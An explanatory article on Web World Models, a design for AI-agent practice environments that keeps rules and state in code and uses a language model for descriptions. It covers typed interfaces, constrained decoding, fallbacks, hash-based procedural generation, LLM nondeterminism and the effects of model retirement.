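# Web World Models: environments for AI agents with rules in code and content from a language model

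## What is a Web World Model, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Galaxy Travel Atlas is a website with a map of an invented galaxy. When the page opens, planets fill the map, but the panel for "mission briefs" is empty. When a visitor clicks on a planet named Velis Minor Node, the panel shows short cards on the planet's terrain, sky, signals and hazards, followed by the opening of a mission. Program code put the planet on the map, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, wrote the brief after the click. Clicking on another planet, Threx Drift Node, brings up a brief with the same layout that describes something like a scrapyard metropolis with different hazards.

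The site is one of seven examples of a Web World Model, a design for virtual environments that divides the work between code and a language model. Ordinary web code, the kind that runs an online shop, holds the rules and the facts they depend on, such as where things are, what a visitor is carrying and what things cost. The language model writes the descriptions, dialogue and stories. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Web World Models*, and called the code's part the physics layer and the model's part the imagination layer. "Physics" is used loosely, and in one example, an endless work of fiction, it covers the length of a page and what happens when the reader turns one. When someone acts in the world, the code works out the result and the model then describes it.

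The authors are Jichen Feng, Yifan Zhang, Chenggong Zhang, Yifu Lu, Shilong Liu and Mengdi Wang, of Princeton University, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Pennsylvania. They posted the paper on 30 December 2025 and a revised version on 10 November 2026. The Decoder covered it in January 2026 in *Web world models could give AI agents consistent environments to explore*.

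The paper presents a design and demonstrations but no measurements. Feng and colleagues did not count how often the generated text breaks a rule or how often a planet comes back unchanged. They also did not train an AI agent in one of their worlds and test what it had learned. They describe a path toward "hallucination-free worlds" (hallucinations are false statements that language models make up), which is a bolder conclusion than this evidence supports. The Decoder found the demonstrations impressive but fairly simple, and pointed out that none shows many agents acting at the same time.

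### Agents, environments and world models

According to the project page for the paper *Web World Models*, the worlds are for human users and language agents. A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. An agent booking a flight might type a city into a search box, read the page that comes back, and click on a departure time. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on and observes, such as the website in this example, a game or a set of software tools.

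The state of an environment at a given moment is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. For the flight, these include the number of seats left, the fare, and whether the airline has already charged the customer's card. An agent usually sees only some of these facts. The page may show the fare but not the seat count, which is stored in the airline's database.

A world model is a system that says what state follows from a given state and action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for language agents, write this as a function:

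ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is an action the agent might take, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the state the model M predicts for the next step. In the flight example, sₜ might be "one seat left, card not charged" and aₜ might be a click on "Buy". A good model would return "no seats left, card charged". Li and colleagues allow M to be a language model or a computer program, as long as it outputs text that an agent can read.

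Not everyone uses the term "world model" so broadly. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and found that its meaning varies by field. Researchers in computer vision may judge a world model by how good its pictures look, while those in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, may judge it by whether it helps an agent do its task. Two papers can therefore both report progress on "world models" without having any results that can be compared. Chu and colleagues use the term only for systems that learn at least partly from data. By that definition, a Web World Model would count as a hybrid at best, because its language model is trained but its rules are built by hand.

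Agents improve with practice, but the live web is a poor place to practise. Pages load slowly, sites limit the number of requests, and many block automated visitors (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *WebWorld*). Some actions also can't be undone. On Amazon alone, an agent can place an order, open an account or change the privacy settings (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*). *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys the same non-refundable flight ticket. In a simulated shop or airline, such mistakes have no real consequences.

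Feng and colleagues also want the world to persist. An agent that is meant to remember and learn over a long time needs a world where the effects of its earlier actions last.

### The case for a middle design

Developers, Feng and colleagues argue, have so far had two ways to build such a place, and neither will do.

One is the ordinary web application. It keeps its facts in a database and changes them by fixed rules, so it behaves predictably, and a developer who finds an error can look up the stored values and trace what went wrong. But the application holds only what somebody has put into it. A travel site with pages on five thousand cities has nothing on the village down the road until an editor adds it. An agent that practises on a small site for long enough will run out of new situations. (The complaint is less fair to sites whose users supply the content. Wikipedia outgrew its founders'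 plans long ago. It applies best to a world that a small team has to fill alone.)

The other approach is to let a model generate everything. The most advanced current example is Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through and change, for instance by adding characters or altering the weather. Such a world is not limited to a fixed list of contents, but according to *Web World Models*, it also lacks a fixed framework. When a model generates the world moment by moment, it is harder to guarantee that a wall, a price or a rule will stay the same.

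The Genie systems provide some support for this. Genie 3 was the current version when Feng and colleagues wrote, and the abstract of the NeurIPS keynote *Genie 3* says that it stays consistent for "minutes". Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, and Google acknowledges that its objects and visual details can still drift, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). The article gives the example of a visitor to a castle who turns a corner, comes back and finds an extra tower. That would be acceptable to a film-maker trying out a shot, but not to the designer of a lasting game world.

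A Genie 4 user who asks for snow has a good deal of control in one sense, but Feng and colleagues use "hard to control" in another. They mean that a user can't set a fact, such as that a door stays locked until the visitor has the key, and rely on it afterwards. On the project page, they write that fully generated worlds seek unlimited environments "at the expense of controllability and practical engineering", and their comparison chart, which The Decoder reprinted in January, marks such worlds as not controllable. In the revised paper of November 2026, they claim only that a fixed framework is harder to maintain and that control is weaker. The evidence supports this milder claim. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Genie produces moving pictures with sound, while the language model in a Web World Model contributes mostly text.

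A Web World Model is meant to combine the strengths of both. Code determines what is true, as in a web application, and a language model writes new material on demand, as in a generated world. Suppose a player tries to buy a sword without enough money. The code checks the player's purse and blocks the sale, and the language model describes the shopkeeper's reaction. The description can't change the player's purse or inventory.

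Feng and colleagues base the design on four principles. First, the rules stay in code, separate from the content that the language model writes. Second, the model's output must fill a typed interface, which is a fixed list of named fields and their data types. Third, the program computes each place from its coordinates with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input, so the place can recur without being stored. Fourth, the program falls back on saved text or simple templates when the model is slow or unavailable.

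Turing Post, an AI newsletter, notes in an explainer on the design that the developer has to plan the fields and rules carefully, and that a first version takes longer to build than a purely generated world. New game mechanics often require new code, and a mistake in a rule can affect the whole world and be hard to undo. Some of the old limit on web applications therefore remains, because what a visitor can do still depends largely on what a programmer thought of, even though the supply of places and stories may be endless.

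### The other meaning of "web world model"

In a different line of research, "web world model" refers to a model that predicts how web pages respond to clicks. Feng and colleagues instead use web code to build the environment.

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues introduced in November 2024 and Feng and colleagues cite as earlier work, is a good example of this other sense. It lets an agent compare the predicted results of several actions before taking one. At each step the agent proposes a few candidate actions and drops those that look irrelevant. A language model then writes a short description of what each remaining action would change on the page. A language model also scores each imagined outcome: 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. The system averages several such scores for each action, carries out the best one on the real site, and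 repeats the process from the resulting page. In an example from the paper, the candidates are to click "Office Products", to click "Electronics" and to type "Disk" into a text box. The agent clicks only "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8.

Gu and colleagues, unlike Feng and colleagues, measured the effect. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on three websites that researchers host themselves, an agent that only reacted to each page completed 17.6% of the tasks. With WebDreamer, using the 2024 model GPT-4o to make the predictions, it completed 23.6%. A rival method, tree search, did slightly better at 26.2%, but it is slow because it tries real clicks and backs up when they lead nowhere. On the shopping tasks it took 786 seconds on average, against 179 for WebDreamer. Tree search also requires resetting the site after a wrong turn, which is possible on a private copy but not on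 a real shop. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. The models are old, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the comparison does show that even imperfect predictions of a page can help an agent.

WebWorld, which Xiao and colleagues at Alibaba and Zhejiang University published in February 2026, applies the same idea to training instead of planning. They trained language models on more than a million records of actions on web pages and the pages that followed. The models can then simulate a website for an agent to practise on, without any code to keep the state. Xiao and colleagues call simulated environments of this kind "web world models" and cite Feng and colleagues' paper as an example, although that paper's design keeps the state in code. Turing Post also presents WebWorld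 as related work that pushes in the same direction.

They share the aim of letting agents avoid the live web, but they can fail in different ways. WebDreamer and WebWorld imitate existing sites, so their predictions can be checked against the real pages and can be wrong. Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to be too optimistic and predicts the outcome the agent intended. If it lets a purchase go through that the real shop would refuse, the agent learns something false about the shop.

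The planet Velis Minor Node exists only in the Galaxy Travel Atlas, so nobody can score the atlas's description of it for accuracy, and accuracy figures for page predictors don't apply to it. The Infinite Travel Atlas, another of the seven examples, is an exception because it writes guides to real places such as Innsbruck and can get them wrong. An invented world has to be tested on whether it obeys its own rules and whether it is still the same on the next visit. Passing those tests would not make it useful for training, because the invented galaxy does not imitate any real website, and an agent could learn to move around it perfectly and be no better at booking a flight.

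## What happens when someone acts in a Web World Model?

In a Web World Model, code settles the result of an action before the language model describes it. Feng and colleagues compare this to a video game, in which a physics engine works out where things are and a separate renderer draws them. They divide the state of the world at step t into two parts:

Sₜ = (φₜ, ψₜ)

S is the whole state, φ (phi) is the physics layer and ψ (psi) is the imagination layer. Two rules take the world from one step to the next:

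φₜ₊₁ = f(φₜ, aₜ)

ψₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | φₜ₊₁)

In the first rule, f is the program's code, which takes the current physics layer and the action aₜ and returns the next physics layer. The code is deterministic, so the same physics layer and action always give the same result.

In the second rule, π is the language model. The vertical bar means "given", and the dot stands for any output the model might produce. The sign ~ means that the model draws its output at random, with some outputs more likely than others. Two players in the same situation can therefore read different descriptions, unless the program controls the randomness with a seed.

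The old imagination layer, ψₜ, is not an input to either rule, so the model's earlier text can't affect what the code computes. Read literally, the second rule also gives the model no access to that text, or even to the action the model is supposed to describe. If a shop refuses a sale, the customer's money and goods stay the same, and nothing in them shows that a sale was attempted. The code therefore has to record the attempt and its result in the physics layer. Bookshelf, the endless work of fiction among the seven examples, departs from the rule by also giving the model a short stretch of recent text, because each new page has to follow on from the last.

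### An invented example: buying fuel

Suppose a traveller in a space game has 40 credits and 3 units of fuel, and has stopped at a depot where fuel costs 10 credits a unit. (The example is invented and does not come from the paper.)

The player asks for 5 units of fuel. The code multiplies 5 by the price of 10 credits, compares the total of 50 with the 40 credits in the traveller's account, and refuses the sale. The player then asks for 3 units, which cost 30 credits, so the code subtracts 30 from the balance and adds 3 to the fuel.

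| Action | Cost | Result | Credits afterwards | Fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 5 units | 50 | Refused | 40 | 3 |
| Buy 3 units | 30 | Accepted | 10 | 6 |

The second purchase is now complete, and the language model has not yet done anything. The program sends it a request to describe the scene in two sentences, together with these facts:

```json
{
  "place": "fuel depot",
  "last_action": "buy_fuel",
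  "quantity": 3,
  "result": "accepted",
  "credits": 10,
  "fuel": 6
}
```

This is JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange named values. After the refused purchase, the program would have sent a quantity of 5, the result "refused", 40 credits and 3 units of fuel.

The model's reply must have two fields. One is `scene`, which holds text. The other is `mood`, which must be "friendly", "weary" or "hostile" and determines which portrait of the attendant appears. The model might return:

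```json
{
  "scene": "The pump coughs twice and falls silent. The attendant hangs up the hose without looking at you.",
  "mood": "weary"
}
```

The code checks that both fields are there, that there are no others, that the scene is short enough for its panel and that the mood is on the list. The reply passes, so the program shows the weary portrait and prints:

> The pump coughs twice and falls silent. The attendant hangs up the hose without looking at you.
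>
> Credits: 10. Fuel: 6.

The code takes the figures in the last line straight from the physics layer, so the model can't get them wrong there.

The first rule works only if the action arrives in a form that the code can use. A button for buying fuel sends the action in that form. If a player types "fill her up" instead, something must first turn the sentence into an action and a number that the code can multiply, and a language model can do that too. If the player is a language agent, it can send the named action directly and receive the JSON facts instead of a screen. The agent's job of choosing actions is separate from describing the depot, even if the same language model does both.

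### What the model can change

Suppose the model had written that the attendant handed back 20 credits. The player would read about the refund, but the balance would still be 10, and the code would reject a request for 2 more units. The order of the steps protects the balance, but the model can still write something false about it.

Objects that the model invents are similar. If the description mentions a wrench on the counter and the player tries to take it, the code finds no wrench in its list of objects. The developer could let the player take such objects by adding a field called `item_found` to the reply, along with code that copies its contents into the traveller's inventory. Feng and colleagues allow for this when they write that a newly generated item must come with the fields that the physics engine needs, such as its weight and cost. The reply then carries information from the model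 into the physics layer, which the two update rules don't include. Some of the demonstrations work this way. In the card game AI Spire, for example, the model designs new cards and the code puts them into play.

The protection therefore depends on which fields the developer includes and what the code does with them. With only `scene` and `mood`, the model cannot give away money. If the developer adds a field called `refund` and the code adds its value to the balance without checking it, the model can give away any amount. Turing Post lists preventing models from altering the world's core logic as an advantage of typed interfaces, which is true of the depot as first described but not of an interface with an unchecked field like `refund`.

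### Typed interfaces

The paper's own example of a typed interface is a single line of TypeScript, a version of the web language JavaScript that adds data types:

`interface Planet {biome: string; hazard: string;}`

The code defines a planet as having two text fields, `biome` and `hazard`. For Velis Minor Node, whose biome in the Galaxy Travel Atlas is "stormglass", the language model might set `hazard` to "crystal storms".

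Feng and colleagues contrast this with how a neural network represents things, which is as vectors, or long lists of numbers. A world model that consists entirely of a network might represent a planet as thousands of numbers, none of which alone stands for the hazard. A developer would have trouble working out from them why a ship had exploded. With a typed interface, the developer can look up the value of `hazard` and correct it if necessary. The language model still uses vectors internally, but it passes named values to the rest of the program.

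The types in this example restrict only the form of the answer. A string can be "acid rain", "none" or any other text. To restrict the content as well, a developer can replace `string` with a list of permitted values, called an enum. AI Spire does this for its cards, which must be attacks, skills or powers, and it also requires their costs to be whole numbers. But −50 is a whole number, and a shop that sold a card for −50 coins would give the buyer 50 coins. Feng and colleagues write that typed interfaces eliminate "structural hallucinations", meaning output of the wrong shape. They also write that these interfaces keep the model's output from violating the application's logic, but that is true only if the code also checks the values.

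Writing the `Planet` interface in TypeScript does not check the model's reply. According to the TypeScript project's introduction for new programmers, the compiler checks the types before the program runs and then erases them, so the interface no longer exists when the reply arrives. The developer has to add a check that works at run time, have the model's provider enforce the same fields, or do both. AI Spire has the provider shape the reply and then validates it.

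### How a provider makes the output fit

The simplest way to get JSON from a model is to ask for it in the prompt, which works most of the time with a good model. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the required format less than 40% of the time on OpenAI's test of complicated schemas. A version of GPT-4o trained for the task reached 93%. Current models may well do better without help, but even a rare failure is a nuisance in a world that calls the model thousands of times a day.

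To reach 100% on the same test, OpenAI used constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one. Constrained decoding rules out any token that would break the format before the program picks. In a simple case from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only a quotation mark or a closing brace may follow the opening brace of a JSON object. The quotation mark starts a field name, and the closing brace ends an empty object. If the schema has required fields, as `Planet` does, constrained decoding also rules out the closing brace.

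The provider finds the permitted tokens by converting the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply, and checking the grammar again after each token. The conversion slows the first request with each schema. In 2024, OpenAI said this delay was under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Later requests with the same schema skip the conversion, so delays are rare in a world that always uses the same few schemas.

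Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, describe the calculation for one token x. In simplified form it is:

P′(x) = P(x) / Z if x is permitted, and P′(x) = 0 if it is not

P(x) is the probability the model gave token x, P′(x) is its probability after the constraint, and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of the permitted tokens. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

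Suppose the model is about to fill in the mood at the fuel depot and gives "weary" a probability of 0.5, "friendly" 0.3 and "bored" 0.2. (For simplicity, each word here is one token.) "Bored" is not on the list, so its probability drops to 0. Z is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and dividing by it raises "weary" to 0.625 and "friendly" to 0.375.

Several earlier studies found that models reason less well when they have to answer in a strict format, which would be a reason to avoid the technique. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on eleven open-source models and concluded that most of the measured loss came from comparing different prompts and output formats. In one comparison, where the task was to join the last letters of a list of names, they kept the prompt and the model's reasoning the same and constrained only the final answer. All six models did better with the constraint, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

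They also give a short proof that the constraint can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the constraint divides it by the Z of each step. No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller. The proof assumes that the correct answer is permitted, and a developer can easily break that assumption. If the list of hazards has no entry for "none", every harmless planet will get a hazard. The experiments also used questions with one right answer, so they don't show whether a strict format makes a description of a planet duller.

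### When a reply fails the check

A reply may not match even an enforced schema. The current developer guides, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, both warn that this can happen if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing. Anthropic's guide adds that Claude models sometimes change the capitalization of a value from a list, so "acid rain" might come back as "acid Rain". The service reports no error, and a program that looks for an exact match will not recognize the hazard.

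Providers also differ in which limits they let a schema set. OpenAI lets a developer set a minimum and maximum for a number, and so does Google, whose Gemini models power several of the demonstrations. Anthropic's service rejects a schema that contains such limits, so a developer who moved the card shop from Gemini to Claude would have to check in code for negative prices. The code should make that check with Gemini too, since Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers always to validate the values themselves. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that "a schema-conforming JSON response may still be factually false".

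A program can repair a small fault itself, such as by ignoring capitalization or replacing a price of −50 with the lowest permitted price. If the fault is larger, it can ask the model again. Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher length limit when a reply has been cut off, and OpenAI suggests retrying when the service does not enforce the schema.

The program completes the traveller's purchase before it contacts the model, so a retry repeats only the request for a description, and the traveller does not pay twice. Some replies can also change the state. If a reply contains an `item_found` field, the code must check the whole reply before it adds anything to the inventory.

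Writing and checking a reply both take time. Feng and colleagues recommend streaming, in which text appears as the model produces it. But a program can't check the whole reply until the model finishes it, so it can either show the text early and risk having to take it back, or make the player wait. The Galaxy Travel Atlas shows that it is "syncing" while the model prepares a mission brief, and Bookshelf streams its pages. At the depot, the program could display the new balance at once and add the attendant's reaction a few seconds later.

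### When the model is slow or unavailable

Feng and colleagues note that calling a language model for every change on the screen would be too expensive, and that the model sometimes fails to respond. They therefore give their worlds three levels of detail, which they call a "fidelity slider".

At the highest level, the model writes new text for the situation, as it did at the depot. If that would take too long, the program drops to the middle level and uses a cache of text saved from earlier requests. The saved text has to fit the new situation, so the depot needs separate entries for a successful purchase and a refusal. The lowest level is a template that the developer wrote in advance, such as "You bought [quantity] units of fuel and have [credits] credits left." The text is dull, but the code fills in the correct numbers, as in "You bought 3 units of fuel and have 10 credits left."

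Web developers have long worked this way. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how a service that gets no answer from another service it relies on can return the last good value from its cache or a fixed response the developer chose in advance. A Web World Model can treat the language model as another service that may fail because the physics layer does not need the model's text to move to the next step.

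According to AWS, an application should keep performing its core function when something it relies on fails. How well a Web World Model can do this when its language model fails depends on what that function is. In the Galaxy Travel Atlas, code draws the map and sets the basic facts about each planet, so a visitor can still travel around and read descriptions made from templates. Cosmic Voyager, a tour of the solar system, switches to descriptions that come with the program, and the visitor can keep flying between the planets. The guide's comments on the current view stop because they depend on the model.

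Without the language model, AI Spire uses stored sample cards, so fights can continue. Players can also type a wish for a card of their own, but the game needs the model to create it.

Feng and colleagues write that the application "remains functional" without its imagination layer. This is a fair description of the galaxy and the card game, but it fits less well for applications people use mainly for the text. During an outage, Bookshelf's code could still turn the pages, but it would have no new text to show.

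## How can a world stay the same between visits without being stored?

A program can easily store the 10 credits and 6 units of fuel that the traveller has at the fuel depot, but a whole galaxy is harder to store. With a billion planets and a kilobyte of facts about each, the developer would have to write and store a terabyte of data, almost all of it about planets that nobody will ever visit.

Procedural generation is a way around this. The program stores a rule instead of the planets, and works out each planet from its coordinates when a visitor arrives. As long as the rule gives the same answer for the same coordinates, a visitor who leaves and comes back finds the same planet, even though the program kept no record of it in the meantime. Feng and colleagues call this object permanence. (Psychologists use the term for a baby's understanding that a toy under a blanket still exists.)

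### A galaxy from one line of arithmetic

The rule starts with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-size number. This one is simple enough to work out on paper:

h(x, y) = (73x + 151y + 17) mod 1000

"Mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000, which is the last three digits. For the planet at (12, 5), the sum is 876 + 755 + 17 = 1,648, so the hash is 648. For its neighbour at (12, 6), the sum is 1,799, so the hash is 799.

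The program still has to turn the hash into a planet. Suppose it has four biomes (desert, ocean, forest, ice) and five hazards (none, acid rain, earthquakes, meteors, radiation), with each list numbered from 0. It divides the hash by 4 and uses the remainder to pick the biome, then divides the hash by 5 and uses that remainder to pick the hazard.

| Visit | Coordinates | Hash | Biome | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
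| First | (12, 5) | 648 | 0, desert | 3, meteors |
| Second | (12, 6) | 799 | 3, ice | 4, radiation |
| Third | (12, 5) | 648 | 0, desert | 3, meteors |

On the third visit the program does the same sum as on the first, so it gets the same desert and the same meteors.

Most planets need more than two facts, so programs often use the hash as a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed always gives the same sequence, though a player can't predict it. For example, a generator that starts from 648 might produce 0.31, 0.87 and 0.05 every time. The program could use the first number for the planet's size, the second for its moons and the third to decide whether anybody lives there.

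A visitor would soon notice the patterns in this galaxy. Each step in the x direction adds 73 to the hash, which always moves the biome on by one, so every row of planets repeats the sequence desert, ocean, forest, ice. There are also only 1,000 possible hashes, which makes the planet at (1012, 5) an exact copy of the one at (12, 5). A practical hash function scrambles its input much more thoroughly and has far more possible values.

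The planets also stay the same only if the developer doesn't change the rule. If the 17 in the formula becomes 18, the hash for (12, 5) becomes 649, and the desert with meteors becomes an ocean with radiation. Every other planet gets a new biome too. Planets also depend on which galaxy they are in. The Galaxy Travel Atlas lets visitors move from one generated galaxy to the next, so a visitor has to return to the same galaxy and coordinates to find a planet again.

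Game developers have used this technique for decades. *Elite*, a space-trading game that David Braben and Ian Bell released in 1984, ran on the BBC Micro, a home computer with 32 kilobytes of memory. The game had eight galaxies of 256 planets each and computed each galaxy from a six-byte seed. Six bytes allow about 281 trillion different seeds, and Braben and Bell had planned to offer that many galaxies, but their publisher persuaded them to settle for eight.

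The 2016 game *No Man's Sky* has 2⁶⁴ possible planets, or about 18 quintillion. Storing even one byte for each would take more than 18 million one-terabyte disks.

*Elite* also used the seed to choose among stock phrases for its short planet descriptions, so each planet's description was the same on every visit. A language model can write much less formulaic descriptions, but its output is much harder to repeat.

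### Can a seed fix what a language model writes?

Feng and colleagues propose having a large language model (LLM) regenerate a planet's description at each visit instead of storing it. In their account, the program passes the planet's coordinates through a hash function to get a seed, which "fixes the LLM's sampling randomness". The model should therefore write the same description each time. They conclude that this gives object permanence "with no storage cost".

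The idea is reasonable, because a language model's randomness comes from a random-number generator. At the fuel depot, the model assigned a probability of 0.625 to "weary" and 0.375 to "friendly". To choose between them, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "weary" if it is below 0.625. With a fixed seed, the draw would be the same every time, say, 0.41, so the attendant would always be weary. The seed also fixes all 300 draws needed for a 300-token description.

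But the seed doesn't fix the probabilities. Suppose the draw is 0.62499, just low enough for "weary". If a tiny difference in the model's calculation on the next visit lowers the probability of "weary" to 0.62498, the program picks "friendly". The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a single changed word can change the rest of the description.

The paper's design needs a guarantee that the same seed will produce the same response, but Google doesn't give one for the Gemini models behind several of the demonstrations. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a guide to the settings that developers can send with a request, promises only "a best effort" to repeat the response when the seed is the same. Changing the model or another setting can alter the response even if the seed stays fixed.

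A developer might try to avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one, so the seed no longer matters. Google Cloud warns that responses can still vary slightly at this setting and describes them as "mostly deterministic".

### Eighty answers to one request

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, even with the temperature at zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

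All 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, began with the same 102 tokens, up to the physicist's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further differences built up over the rest of each answer. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. No such fact constrains the description of an invented planet, so a small early difference could lead to the visitor reading about an abandoned port instead of a busy one.

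The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,234 again, which it again rounds to 1,230. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 rounds to 1,240. The order of the additions has changed the total. (The toy hash has no such problem, because it uses whole numbers and doesn't round.)

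Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one request to the next. Thinking Machines found that, when a language model writes, the order doesn't depend on which of the graphics chip's many processors finishes first, although this is a common explanation. The company multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a graphics chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

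The real cause was the number of other people using the service. A server saves time by processing requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, because a method that keeps every processor busy with 200 requests may leave most of them idle with two. The same request can therefore involve a different order of additions at noon than at midnight, and produce slightly different probabilities. This affects graphics chips, ordinary processors and TPUs (Google's AI chips).

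In a world that relies on regenerated text, a planet could change between visits depending on how many other people are using the same language model when the visitor returns.

Thinking Machines also found a way to prevent this. The company rewrote three basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. When it repeated the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, in which a smaller model wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens, the ordinary software took 26 seconds and the first repeatable version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software. The company had put little effort into speed, so later versions could well be faster.

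With this change, the seed should do what Feng and colleagues want, because both the random draws and the probabilities would repeat. But only whoever runs the model can make the change, so a developer who sends requests to Gemini has no control over this. A developer who runs an open-weight model on a rented server can make it, but also has to keep the same kind of chip and the same software version, since either can affect the rounding.

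Developers using two newer Gemini models have also lost control of the temperature setting since then. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*, the guide to the two models released in July 2026, explains that both ignore the setting and that future generations will reject requests that include it. For more predictable output, the guide recommends a system instruction (a standing instruction sent with every request) with explicit rules. An instruction to mention the hazard first and stop after two sentences would make the descriptions more alike, but a planet's second description could still differ from its first.

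### The Galaxy Travel Atlas saves its text

The Galaxy Travel Atlas saves the model's text in files and uses each planet's seed to find the right one, so it doesn't depend on the model to generate the same text again. Feng and colleagues describe this storage as "file-backed caches keyed by the procedural seed".

With the toy hash, when someone visits (12, 5), the code computes 648 and looks for a description saved under that number. If there is one, the code displays it without contacting the model. Otherwise, the code asks the model for a description, saves the reply under 648 and displays it. The next visitor gets the saved text, word for word.

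Feng and colleagues say they use caches because of the cost of calling the model, but the files also provide the permanence that the paper credits to the seed. The claim of "no storage cost" is therefore true of the map, which the code can recompute at any time, but not of the descriptions. The section on the atlas makes the narrower claim that returning to the same coordinates always gives the same *physical* state without a database lookup, which hashing does achieve.

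Saving the text takes little space, because the atlas has to store it only for planets that somebody has visited, however many others the code could generate. At two kilobytes per description, a million visited planets would take up two gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A developer therefore has little reason to try to make the model's text perfectly repeatable instead of saving it.

The saved files need more care than an ordinary cache. A program can normally delete its cache safely because it can fetch or compute the contents again. Here, the cache is the only record of the text people read in the world. If somebody clears it to free up space, the model will write new descriptions, and the old ones will be lost unless there is a backup.

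Feng and colleagues also recommend serverless hosting, in which a provider starts copies of a program when requests arrive and shuts them down afterwards. Files that a copy saves on its own machine usually disappear with it, so the developer has to keep each planet's text in separate storage that every copy can reach. If two people click on a new planet at the same moment, the program has to choose one of the two resulting descriptions and show it to both. If the model is down during the first visit, the program shouldn't save the dull template it displays instead, or it will become the planet's permanent description.

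Naming a description's file after the seed can also cause problems, because two planets can have the same seed. In the toy galaxy, (12, 5) and (1012, 5) both have the hash 648, so they would share a description. Larger hashes make this less likely but don't rule it out. A 32-bit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, but there is an even chance that at least two of 77,000 planets share a value. The developer can avoid the problem by including the coordinates in the file name.

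### What happens when the provider replaces the model

A world that regenerates its text also needs the same model to remain available for as long as the world exists. Feng and colleagues report that the planet descriptions in Cosmic Voyager come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google released that model in June 2025 and has since replaced it in the Gemini API, the service developers' programs use to send requests to Gemini.

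Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini separately from the Gemini API, first planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 June 2026, then moved the date to 16 October. Before that date, requests briefly failed with a message that the model was "no longer available", and developers reported outages in a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*. On 18 September Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models in the Gemini API to developers who had used them before, but wrote in its release notes that they were "not deprecated".

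That changed within seven weeks. Google declared Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's notices. Since 1 December, requests for it have gone automatically to a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The arrangements may differ on Google Cloud. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer there described a notice that the model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October.

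A new model assigns different probabilities to its tokens, so the old seed no longer leads to the old text. If a galaxy regenerated its descriptions on every visit, all of them could change on the day of the switch. The map would look the same, and the program might not report any error. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent switch like this is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown at least produces an error on the first day. (Some requests do fail after the switch, if they use settings that the new model rejects.)

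When a provider retires a model without redirecting the requests, the program normally gets an error. A Web World Model can then fall back on its templates. The effect on the visitor depends on whether the program has saved its text:

| How the world keeps its text | The old model returns an error | Requests go to a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates it from the seed | Templates replace all descriptions | New descriptions replace all the old ones |
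| Saves it after the first visit | Visited planets stay the same, and new ones get templates | Visited planets stay the same, and new ones get the new model's style |

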